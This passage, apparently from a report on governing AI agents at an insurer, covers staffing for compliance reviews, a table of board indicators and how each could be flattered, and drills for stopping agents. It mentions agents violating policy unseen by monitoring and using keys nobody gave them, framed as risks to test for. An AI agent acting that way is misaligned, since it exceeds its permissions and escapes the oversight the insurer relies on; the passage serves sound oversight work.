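Staffing needs depend on how many agents there are and how often they change. Suppose the insurer runs 40 agents, each of which gets a new model, tool or set of instructions six times a year, and a proper review takes a day and a half. The reviews would take 360 working days a year, which is more than one and a half full-time jobs, not counting incident investigations. If four people share the duty phone, each is on call one week in four. An insurer that gives all this work to one officer who also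 handles sanctions and bribery probably doesn't expect that officer to review many changes.

EY's test of executives suggests that general training won't replace an engineer in the compliance department. A small company could share an engineer with other companies or hire one for each review. If it buys the review from outside, it should follow the lesson from Gujarat and have the compliance officer or the board, rather than the product team, choose and pay the reviewer.

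### Signs that the function works

Deloitte suggests measuring governance by results such as the time needed to revoke an agent's access, the number of unresolved policy exceptions and the average time to detect and contain an incident. These figures are harder to flatter than a self-rating of "mature". Together with refusals and suspensions, they would give the insurer's board a short list to look at every quarter:

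| Indicator | Warning sign | How somebody could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Launches refused or changed after review | None in a year | Refuse trivial requests |
| Agents suspended | Triggers in the logs but no suspensions | Call real incidents false alarms |
| Exceptions past their end date | The number keeps growing | Renew them automatically |
| Time to stop an agent | More than a few minutes, or much longer at weekends | Announce the drill in advance |
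| Time to answer a request | Longer than the project itself would take | Approve without reading |
| Agents found outside the inventory | Any with access to payments or customer files | Stop looking |

The more launches a compliance officer reviews without refusing one, the less likely it is that excellent teams explain the record. If one proposal in ten deserved refusal, the chance that none of 40 did would be about 1.5%. A high refusal rate isn't good in itself, because teams may be submitting poor proposals or the officer may be refusing out of fear. The board should read a few of the decisions, including some approvals, and check whether anyone overruled the officer.

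A year without suspensions could mean that the agents acted safely or that monitoring missed their violations. The insurer can test the monitoring by planting a harmless violation, such as a test agent that uses a key nobody gave it, and seeing whether anyone reacts.

How long exceptions have been in place is more informative than how many there are. Ten week-long exceptions during a storm are less worrying than one that has let the claims agent pay up to $20,000 without approval since the spring.

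The time it takes to stop an agent is the easiest of these to measure honestly. Somebody outside the product team starts an unannounced drill on a weekend night and records when the alert goes out, when a person answers and when the last copy of the agent loses its access. The board should see the slowest result as well as the average. If three drills take 4 minutes each and the fourth takes 3 hours because the duty officer's phone was off, the average is 48 minutes, which isn't close to any of the four results.
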